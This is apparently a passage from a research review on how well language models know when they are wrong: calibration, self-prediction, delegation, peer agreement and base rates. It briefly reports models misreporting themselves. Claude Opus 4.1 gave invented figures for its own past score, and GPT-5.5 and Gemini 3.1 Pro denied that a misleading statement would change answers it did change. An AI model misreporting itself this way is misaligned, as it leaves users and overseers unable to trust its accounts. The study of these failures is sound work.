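After these controls, many of the models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, which explains 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models tended to do better.

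Part of the weakness comes from the measure, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck and the internal signal may itself be poor. Ackerman therefore also used the token probabilities from the first test, which show how evenly a model spread its probability across the options. Their partial correlation with delegation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. So some models seem to act on an internal signal of uncertainty, even though that signal only moderately predicts whether they are right.

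The guess about college-educated people, combined with other signs of difficulty that anyone could see, often tracked delegation as closely as the model's own correctness did, or more closely. This doesn't show how much the guess contributed by itself, and several features together can fit the decisions better than one measure simply because there are more of them.

Ackerman reports how these cues related to the decision to delegate, but not how well the guess about college-educated people predicted whether the model answered correctly. Delegation can't substitute for correctness here, because the models often used the cues wrongly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

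In a separate test, Ackerman asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right. Compared with the decisions in the game, these self-reports were mostly more closely related to visible signs of difficulty and less closely related to the models' token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore reflected less private information than the decisions did. The models also rated the same questions for college-educated people, so comparing both ratings with the models' results would directly test which one predicts errors better.

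Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for its team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, which happened on two question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave invented facts about itself as reasons for its choices. It was never given its score on the earlier questions, but its explanations put that score at 22%, 36% and 64% at different times.

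### Knowing one's behaviour and knowing whether it is right

The strongest evidence for private self-knowledge concerns what a model will do, not whether it will be correct. A model could predict with certainty that it would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and still fail to recognize that the answer is wrong.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that these models predicted themselves more accurately than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues note that the advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not reliably extend to new kinds of task.

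*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to study explanations. A model first judged a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted, once without the explanation and once with it, how it would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The score was the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed. For example, if it raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score was 33%.

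To test for private knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For all five families they tested, the model's own explanation was more useful:

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
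| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

These differences are reliable, but small compared with what the families share. Another family's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. Some of the remaining benefit may arise because some models wrote out their reasoning before answering and could refer back to it. That can't explain the result for Gemma 3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

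Mayne and colleagues also found explanations that misled all five predictors. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

Self-prediction had no consistent advantage in a broader set of tests. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict, among other things, whether a change in a prompt would alter their answers, how often a feature would appear in their output and how likely they were to answer correctly. They compared each model's predictions with those of a simple rule that used the model's usual behaviour but no information about the particular example. Current models beat that rule on some tasks but still made basic mistakes. For example, Claude Opus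 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one exercise would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models answered "no" when asked whether the statement would change their answers.

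Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the predictions of three open models. But when Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to predict how often a change would alter an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. If the training had taught the models to draw on their own inner workings, each should have become better at predicting itself than another model was. One other pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction on this task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

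### Asking other models instead of asking again

When private knowledge is this weak, a user may learn more from asking a few other models than from asking the same one repeatedly. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared the two methods on 500 MMLU questions, with five small models as targets. Ali measured each target's confidence by sampling 100 answers per question, then separately counted how many of two other models gave the same answer as the target. These two were the largest available models from different families, and for most targets at least one was much larger than the target. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the target's answer was right.

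| Target | 100 samples of its own | Agreement of two large peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 0.774 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.699 | 0.820 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.677 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.809 | 0.801 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the peers were Mistral Small 22B and Gemma 2 9B. Running both once took about 1/22 of the computation needed for 100 samples. A peer with different knowledge can expose a mistake that the model makes every time, which repeated sampling can't do because it only shows whether the model's answers vary.

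The choice of peers mattered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC across all 253 pairs of the 23 other models in the study was 0.671, which was not significantly better than sampling. All 23 together reached 0.758, slightly less than the two large models. For Mistral 7B and SmolLM2, however, a typical pair beat 100 samples.

Closely related models make poor peers because they tend to make the same mistakes. After allowing for each model's overall ability and each question's difficulty, Ali found that the remaining errors of pairs of models had an average correlation of −0.04. The correlation was 0.40 for Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and 0.27 for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B chose option A in 81% of its replies, so its agreement with another model's "A" means very little. Such habits don't explain the result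 for Qwen2.5-7B, since its two peers did about as well when Ali changed the order of the options.

Phi-3-mini gained nothing from its peers because its own samples were already the most informative of the five, with an AUROC of 0.809. In all these comparisons, the peers answered the questions themselves, and Ali did not test whether a model could have guessed the peers' answers.

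## Changing the question: effort, answer-free estimates and someone else's answer

A direct test would ask a model both "How sure are you?" and "What share of people would get this right?" about the same questions, then check which reply better predicts the model's own errors. No published study appears to have done this. Ackerman came closest, collecting both replies from the same models but using them only as controls for the Delegate Game.

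Ackerman's way of turning replies into numbers would suit a direct test. The models chose from ranges such as 20–40%, and Ackerman averaged the midpoints, weighting each by the probability that the model gave to that range. A model that gives equal probability to 20–40% and 40–60% gets a score of 40%, which avoids many of the ties that round numbers cause. But the top range for other people was "over 80%", while the scale for the model itself split that range at 90%, so the self-report could separate easy questions more finely.

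Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, in which the model could either pass or answer and gain or lose a point. The model's estimate about college-educated people predicted its decisions to pass better than its decisions to delegate, by 0.07 in AUROC. A model seems to rely more on how hard the question looks in general when it has no particular teammate to compare itself with, and ordinary questions about confidence don't mention a teammate either.

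Rewording the ordinary confidence question changes little. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model about 100 queries in two ways, telling them either to rate their confidence in the answer or to give a confidence score with the answer. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Rewording also doesn't remove the main weakness of self-reports. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four non-reasoning models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held across different framings and formats, and four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

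Other experiments change what the model has to judge. The table compares shortened versions of their questions with the two a direct test would use.

| Question to the model | Whose success it judges | Unit | Whose answer it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure are you that your answer is right? | Its own | One question | Its own |
| What share of people would get this right? | Other people's | One question | Nobody's |
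| How many of these ten can you answer? | Its own | Ten questions | Nobody's |
| How many of these ten can a layman answer? | Another person's | Ten questions | Nobody's |
| How sure are you that this user's answer is right? | The user's | One question | The user's |
| How much effort did this take? | Its own | One question | Its own |
| Which of these two are you surer of? | Its own | Two questions | Its own |

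### Ten questions at a time, without the answers

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, adapted the quizzes that Moore and Healy gave to people. They showed three models ten multiple-choice science questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly. The models answered the questions in response to a separate prompt. Xu and colleagues call this answer-free confidence estimation. It still asks the model about itself, but about ten questions at once instead of one, and with the answers out of view.

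In a second version, which changed only the unit, the model answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. The table gives the average ECE over physics, chemistry and biology at three levels, from high school to expert.

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, with the answer | 0.270 | 0.332 | 0.232 |
| Ten questions, with the answers | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.179 |
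| Ten questions, without the answers | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| The same percentage every time, chosen in hindsight | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.159 |

The first three rows are averages of the nine separate results for each model. The paper's own averages for GPT-4o and Claude appear to be swapped, so the 58% reduction reported for GPT-4o is Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

Asking about a set of ten questions instead of a single question lowered the error for GPT-4o and slightly for Llama, but raised it for Claude. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' study, by contrast, students gave much lower estimates for a whole set than for single answers. Removing the answers helped all three models, so having just answered the questions evidently did not help them estimate how badly they had done. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a similar result for trivia, predictions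 and a drawing game. People and four language models all overestimated their performance beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards.

The last row of the table shows that a model can get a low ECE without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. If Llama had given 56% for every quiz, its average error would have been the same as with answer-free estimates. Claude at a constant 54% and GPT-4o at a constant 71% would have done only slightly worse. These constants were chosen with hindsight, but they show that most of the improvement could have come just from giving lower numbers.

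Results on the easiest questions fit that explanation. Llama and Claude answered close to 90% of the high-school and college biology questions correctly, and their ordinary confidence was accurate, with an average ECE of 0.02 for Llama and 0.03 for Claude. Answer-free estimates raised both averages to 0.14. On the expert questions, where ordinary confidence was much too high, answer-free estimates lowered GPT-4o's average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16. GPT-4o's answer-free estimates also varied more with difficulty than its ordinary confidence did, while the other two models' estimates changed fairly little.

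The method also worked for questions without answer options. On 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, GPT-4o's ordinary confidence averaged 87%, although it got 31% right. Its answer-free estimates averaged 25%, and its accuracy was 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for these estimates, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here. Even 0.11 would be far better than the 0.56 for ordinary confidence.

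These results don't show whether answer-free estimates help a user find wrong answers. An estimate for a whole quiz, like the students' totals, can't identify which answers are wrong. At best it could separate hard quizzes from easy ones, and Xu and colleagues do not report a ranking measure for that.

A model can also make an answer-free estimate for a single question, but this worked badly in one study. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better, but asking before the model answers isn't enough by itself to make the estimate accurate.

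Training the models on their own accuracy and reading the estimate from their activations raised the correlation to 0.73. But on unfamiliar topics, the trained estimates mostly reflected how consistently a model would choose the same option, so they were much too high when the model consistently chose a wrong one.

### Experts, laymen and random people

Xu and colleagues then asked the model how many of ten questions another person, called A, could answer correctly. They described A as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they told the model that it was that person and had it answer the questions.

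All three models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman. GPT-4o and Llama also rated the random person too low by the study's measure, while Claude's estimates for that person were closer. The models' accuracy hardly changed with the role. Xu and colleagues conclude that stated confidence follows stereotypes about the role instead of performance.

Their measure compares each estimate with the model's score while it plays the role. Suppose a model expects to get six questions right itself and expects a layman to get three, then gets five right both as itself and as a layman. Its overplacement score for the layman is

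(3 − 5) − (6 − 5) = −3

which counts as underrating the layman by three questions. But if real laymen get three right, the estimate was perfect. The model's mistake, if it made one, was to answer five questions correctly while pretending to be a layman.

Telling a model that it is a layman doesn't remove what it knows about physics. Similarly, GPT-5 did about equally well on exam questions whether it answered as itself or as a weak student. A persona's score therefore doesn't measure how people would do. To check an estimate about laymen, researchers would need to give the same questions to laymen.

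The replies could still be used for something close to the missing direct test. For each quiz, Xu and colleagues had the model's score, its estimate for itself and its estimate for a random person. Comparing how well the two estimates rank the quizzes by the model's score would show which one better predicts where the model does badly. Comparing them by ECE would be misleading, because an estimate for laymen could look well calibrated for the model just because laymen know less.

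In another experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the models to play a person of a particular race, gender and age, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude became underconfident in all these roles, while their accuracy again stayed about the same. GPT-4o's estimates changed little across roles. Because the model was supposed to be the person, its lower estimates are harder to defend as guesses about somebody else.

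In *Generalized Correctness Models*, changing only the name of the model being judged made little difference. Trained models predicted their own success hardly better than another model's.

A prompt can also ask about difficulty without mentioning a person. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models take a graduate economics exam and, in a separate conversation, rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. Models were right on about 67% of the tasks in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the hardest. If the quarters were equal in size, these figures would give an AUROC of about 0.62. Nearly all of the ratings' predictive value comes from the hardest tasks, since accuracy was about the same in the two easiest quarters.

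The study also added a misleading detail to some tasks. This lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the tasks rated easiest but by only 6 on those rated hardest, so a rating of "easy" was least reliable when the task contained such a detail. The prompt did not specify whom the tasks were hard for, so the ratings could combine guesses about students, other models and the model itself.

### The same answer from someone else

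A chat model receives a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn contains it. The prompts either put an answer in the model's turn and asked about "your answer", or put the same answer in the user's turn and asked about "the answer". Both versions used the same question and the same unit.

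The researchers tested six open models on MMLU. On average across the models, confidence was 16 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answers in the P(True) format, 18 points higher when models gave a percentage and 27 points higher when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Models that deferred to users would have been less confident in their "own" answers.

The remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. It needs no retraining, and it lowered the average calibration error in every format:

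| Format | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier, model's turn | Brier, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Verbal phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The errors are so large partly because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. Three in four of these answers were therefore wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. Someone who always said 25% would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. After the remedy, only the verbal phrases had a better Brier score than that, and only slightly.

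Models also failed to treat the options as alternatives. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the format, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as their own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's turn. Putting the answers in the user's turn therefore removed only part of the overconfidence. Michael and colleagues also had models judge answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them deliberately false, and the models were still overconfident on average.

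The size of the effect varied widely between models. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, Qwen3 30B's ECE fell from 0.676 to 0.329, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell only from 0.414 to 0.394. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in its own answers, depending on the format. The effect also appeared in school maths, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options, so it doesn't depend on listing the options.

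The study does not report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the remedy helps to rank right answers above wrong ones or just lowers all the confidence scores. There are hints that it does more than lower scores, because models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's turn but up to 60% when they appeared in the model's own. Overall, though, the researchers saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

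A model asked to rate someone else's answer is still judging whether that answer is correct, not how hard the question is for others, and it can use everything it knows to do so. If a user submits "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital is Canberra should give the answer a low rating, even if it thinks most people would get the question right.

### Rating effort and ability

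Another approach keeps the person, the unit and the ownership the same but changes the quality that the model rates. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, maths, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, how well the model understood it and how able it was to do it), three concerned feelings or motives, such as how pleasant the task was, and the last was confidence.

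Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how well each rating predicted failure, treating high effort as a warning sign. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure best. The table shows the average gain in AUROC from replacing confidence with each model's best rating.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | +0.101 | +0.067 |
| Open | +0.084 | +0.089 |

These gains are somewhat overstated because they use whichever of the seven ratings turned out best for each model. The ratings are noisy, so part of the best one's lead will be due to luck. Choosing effort before the test would probably produce a smaller gain.

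Other results suggest that the advantage is real. Adding effort ratings to a statistical model that already used confidence improved its predictions for every language model, and on average it helped more than adding any other single rating. Ratings of pleasantness and other feelings added almost nothing by themselves, so the gain doesn't come simply from asking more questions. Effort and ability also did about as well as more elaborate ways of asking for confidence, such as having the language model reason first or give its four best guesses with a probability for each.

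Ratings of effort predicted failure best on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. This may be because a model's working on a reasoning problem contains evidence of effort, such as long calculations and abandoned attempts. When a model recalls a name, it may produce a wrong one in as few words as the right one.

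This pattern did not closely follow subject area. Within the eight areas, effort was most often the best predictor and confidence rarely was, but no area consistently favoured one rating across models. The amount of reasoning a new task requires is therefore a better guide to which rating to ask for than whether the task belongs to science or coding.

Averaging all seven ratings made predictions worse, lowering AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12 compared with confidence alone. Weights learned from past results worked much better. For proprietary models, the best method raised AUROC by 0.05 on standard tasks and 0.11 on hard ones. For open models, the gains were 0.11 and 0.17. The useful ratings evidently contain some information that confidence lacks, but a user needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong to learn how to weigh them.

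Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence estimates, and this changed little with model size. But a user still needs a fitted curve to convert an effort rating into a probability of success.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings reflect information only the model has, such as how its own attempt went, or just the general difficulty of the task.

### Which of two questions

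Stated confidence often fails to rank answers because too many answers get the same number. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) note that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions in 12 data sets. If that half contained half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, a quarter of all right-wrong pairs would be tied. Even if GPT-4 ordered all the remaining pairs correctly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.875.

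Shrivastava and colleagues avoid these ties by showing a model two questions with its own answers and asking which one it is more confident it answered correctly. The model now compares questions in pairs, but it still judges whether its own answers are correct, not which question is harder.

The method treats each question as a player in a tournament:

1. The model answers all the questions.
2. Each question meets several others, chosen at random, and the model picks the one it is surer of.
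3. A rating system turns these wins and losses into a score for each question.

One of the rating systems they tried, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each question a positive strength s and assumes that question i beats question j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j) = σ(ln s_i − ln s_j)

This has the same form as the Rasch model, except that it compares a question with another question instead of with a test-taker. The strengths are fitted to make the AI model's choices as probable as possible. They can be useful even if some choices contradict each other, for example when the model chooses the first question over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first.

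Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They mainly measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible share of questions. A model that gets 70% right and ranks its answers at random scores about 70%. Confidence scores from pairwise comparisons beat ordinary stated confidence by 3.5% on average, and beat a method that combined 15 sampled answers and their confidence by 1.7%.

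Llama 3.1 405B gained most, with improvements of 6.1% and 4.9%. GPT-4o improved by 3.2% and 1.8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than with repeated sampling. Stating lower numbers for every answer can reduce ECE but would not change this measure, so these gains are harder to get. But the method takes several comparisons per question, and its scores only rank questions within the set, so someone with a single question would need to compare it with others whose results are already known.

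Researchers could rerun the same tournament using the question "Which of these would more people get right?", with or without showing the model its own answers. The scores would estimate how hard the questions are for others and would avoid the ties that round percentages produce. Researchers could compare these scores directly with those that Shrivastava and colleagues obtained from the model's confidence in itself.

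## Giving a model base rates or its own past results

Rewording a question gives a model no new information about how often it is wrong. *Generalized Correctness Models* points out that current language models have no built-in record of how they did on earlier tasks. A model that has failed at one kind of task a hundred times can therefore be just as confident the next time, unless someone gives it that record.

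A model's own results on similar tasks are a closer reference class than the results of people or other models, because they already reflect the model's strengths and weaknesses. If 40% of people can do a task, someone still has to work out how much better or worse the model is than people. The reference-class problem remains even with the model's own results, because someone must decide which tasks count as similar.

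Someone also has to check the model's answers to build the record, and a few checks are not enough. Four successes in ten fit a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, while 40 in a hundred narrow the range to between 30% and 50%. The record describes only one version of the model, so an update can make it misleading. A guess about how others would do is less specific, but it's available immediately for a new model or a new kind of task.

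### Correcting a stated 90%

Suppose a model states 90% on a type of task where it has succeeded 40% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky's formula moves the estimate toward the record, with r now the correlation between the model's estimates and its results on such tasks:

- With r at 0.2, the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.2 × (90 − 40), or 50%.
- With r at 0.6, it is 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 40), or 70%.

Both figures are too high if the model states about 90% on every task of this type. The formula assumes the estimates are right on average, so that a high estimate means the task looks unusually easy. If the model's confidence on these tasks averages 85%, a stated 90% is only five points above its usual level. Subtracting the 45 points by which its confidence usually exceeds its success rate leaves 45%, and the formula then gives 41% with r at 0.2 and 43% with r at 0.6. A useful record therefore includes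 both the result and the confidence the model stated each time. The offset and slope in Platt scaling make both corrections at once.

Stating 90% on every such task would give a Brier score of 0.49, and stating 40% would give 0.24. But stating 40% on every task doesn't show which ones the model will fail.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models correct themselves when they can see their earlier results. They first measured confidence without showing the models these results, using 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before trying it. All the Llama, GPT and Claude models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

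In the next experiment, the model played a contractor who receives nine coding tasks, one after another. For each task, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier tasks, decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

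Each model went through 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so at each position it could solve the task in exactly half of the sequences. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would earn nothing on average. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models usually learned more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

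The higher profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since ranking barely improved. AUROC rose slightly for most models, did not rise for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several smaller models. A model that has not been using its existing ranking can earn more without improving it. Under standard assumptions, a model with an AUROC of 0.7 would earn about 3 cents per contract if it accepted 95% of them, but 14 cents if it accepted only the half it was most confident about.

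Every model remained overconfident, expecting to solve more than half of the tasks even on the ninth contract. Each model nearly always accepted a contract when its inflated estimate was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. The models were averse to risk, so their thresholds were higher than the 50% at which a contract breaks even. This explains how a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted. A model with a threshold of 70%, for example, would accept a contract at 75% confidence but decline it at 65%.

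Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, leaving out the 676 on which the models differed. Any one model's result would therefore have predicted the others' perfectly, and self-knowledge could have added nothing. This means the experiment can't show whether a record helps a model recognise tasks that are hard for it in particular.

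The models' records were also incomplete because they had no results for the tasks the models declined. If a model correctly declines the hardest tasks, its record will contain mostly successes and will overstate how well it would do on all tasks.

The experiment also shows how quickly a record of past results can become outdated. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after Barkan and colleagues had chosen the tasks. For each new model, they had to replace any task that it solved and the older models had failed, or the reverse.

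### A practice game before the real questions

A model can also build a record on practice questions. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had four models play a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models stated their confidence in each answer and received a score based on a proper scoring rule. An answer given with 90% confidence gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong, while one given with 99% confidence gained 60 if right and lost 187 if wrong.

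The researchers then put a log of the game before each new question. It listed every answer, confidence and score, along with the model's running accuracy and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The table shows the effect of this log alone, averaged over academic questions, trivia and school maths.

| Model | ECE without log | ECE with log | AUROC without log | AUROC with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
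| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.641 | 0.658 |

Calibration improved a little for every model. Ranking improved for the two models that had been worst at it and declined for the other two.

The full method also tells the model to think step by step, and it lowered average ECE to 0.130. Most of that gain came from the reasoning, which lowered ECE to 0.166 without the log. Reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, so many overconfident answers became correct. Adding the log to the reasoning reduced ECE further but lowered AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677.

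The log by itself removed only a small part of the worst overconfidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama solved only about 12% of the maths problems, and the log lowered its ECE on them from 0.833 to 0.770. On trivia, which resembles the practice questions more closely, the log lowered Llama's ECE from 0.199 to 0.170, a smaller drop in absolute terms but a larger one in proportion. In the full method, ten practice questions often worked as well as 50, and a log of 100 made Llama's calibration on the academic questions worse.

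The scoring rule mattered little. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. They call this rule proper, but it isn't. If q is the true chance of being right, the expected score is

(2q − 1) × (c − 0.25)

so a model that is right more than half the time scores best by always stating the highest confidence allowed. Yet logs scored this way worked almost as well, with an average difference in ECE of only 0.011. The models may have learned more from seeing which answers were right and wrong than from the points.

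Training a model on its own past results can improve how well its confidence separates successes from failures much more than putting those results in the prompt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen agent to state its confidence at each step of a task, and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. In three simulated environments, the AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Unlike putting a log in the prompt, this training requires many recorded attempts and access to the model's weights.

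### Asking for a base rate

Researchers have tested base rates most directly in forecasts of world events, such as whether a company will declare bankruptcy by a given date. The reference class in these experiments is a set of similar events instead of the model's past answers, so they test whether the outside view improves a model's predictions in general. They provide only indirect evidence about whether it would help the model predict its own errors.

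Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models answered 100 questions about events that resolved after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, "Base Rate First", the researchers asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to adjust from there. In another, they asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

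The researchers planned two analyses in advance. The main one accounted for the four models answering the same questions, while the simpler one treated every forecast as independent. Negative changes in the table are improvements. The p-values are corrected for testing 37 prompts, since about two would otherwise pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | p | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | p |
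|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | 0.57 | −0.009 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | below 0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |

The paper reports corrected p-values of 0.77 for the first three prompts in the main analysis, but it appears to have applied the correction twice. The test statistics imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.01 for the "100 similar cases" prompt and 0.04 for "Base Rate First". Correcting once raises these to 0.13 and 0.25, so neither result is convincing, though both are stronger than the published figures suggest.

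Even if the gains are real, they are small. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.014 is about 6%. Part of that improvement may come from lower forecasts. Both prompts reduced the average forecast from 45% to 43%, which helps on any set of questions where most events don't happen, even if the model hasn't found a good reference class.

A second study combined the most promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. On the same 100 questions, using both base-rate prompts improved the Brier score by only 0.004, and combining "Base Rate First" with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. No combination was significantly better than the plain request after correction. If the first gains had been robust, they should have appeared again on the same questions.

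An earlier test, in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), was even less favourable. A prompt to examine base rates gave a worse Brier score than the simplest prompt, as did every other strategy. But the simplest prompt may have had an unfair advantage, because the model mostly guessed "no", which was usually right. According to *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of forecasting systems, the model scored 0.050 on events that did not happen and 0.341 on events that did.

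### Supplying a measured base rate

A prompt to consider base rates relies on the frequencies the model remembers. Supplying a measured frequency avoids this weakness, and that frequency is a strong forecast by itself. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without letting them search for information. On the more recent questions, using the overall share of events that happened as the forecast every time gave a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models improved on that by only 0.024 to 0.033, and a small Qwen model did worse.

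Current forecasting systems often use base rates, but few studies test their effect separately. The bot that won a Metaculus forecasting tournament in the second quarter of 2025 researched the outside view and the details of the case separately, according to accelxr. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a news archive and a tool for running code, which they could use to calculate base rates. This lowered the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, though none was as accurate as the forecasts implied by market prices. Because the agents received both tools together, the study doesn't show whether base rates caused the gain.

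In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) examined the effect of supplying a base rate. Murphy's agent searches the web and, after each step, updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. For questions about data series, such as whether a share price will rise, the prompt included how often similar questions had resolved "yes". The base rate had a negligible effect on the agent, which found better data by searching. For questions from prediction markets, adding the current market price substantially improved the forecasts.

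Murphy also built a baseline without a language model, which used the market price where there was one and the base rate elsewhere. Of the four AI systems in the comparison, only Murphy's agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, did significantly better than this baseline overall. Its advantage was clear on the data series, where its Brier score was about 0.139, compared with 0.174 for the base rate. On market questions, its lead over the market price could be due to chance.

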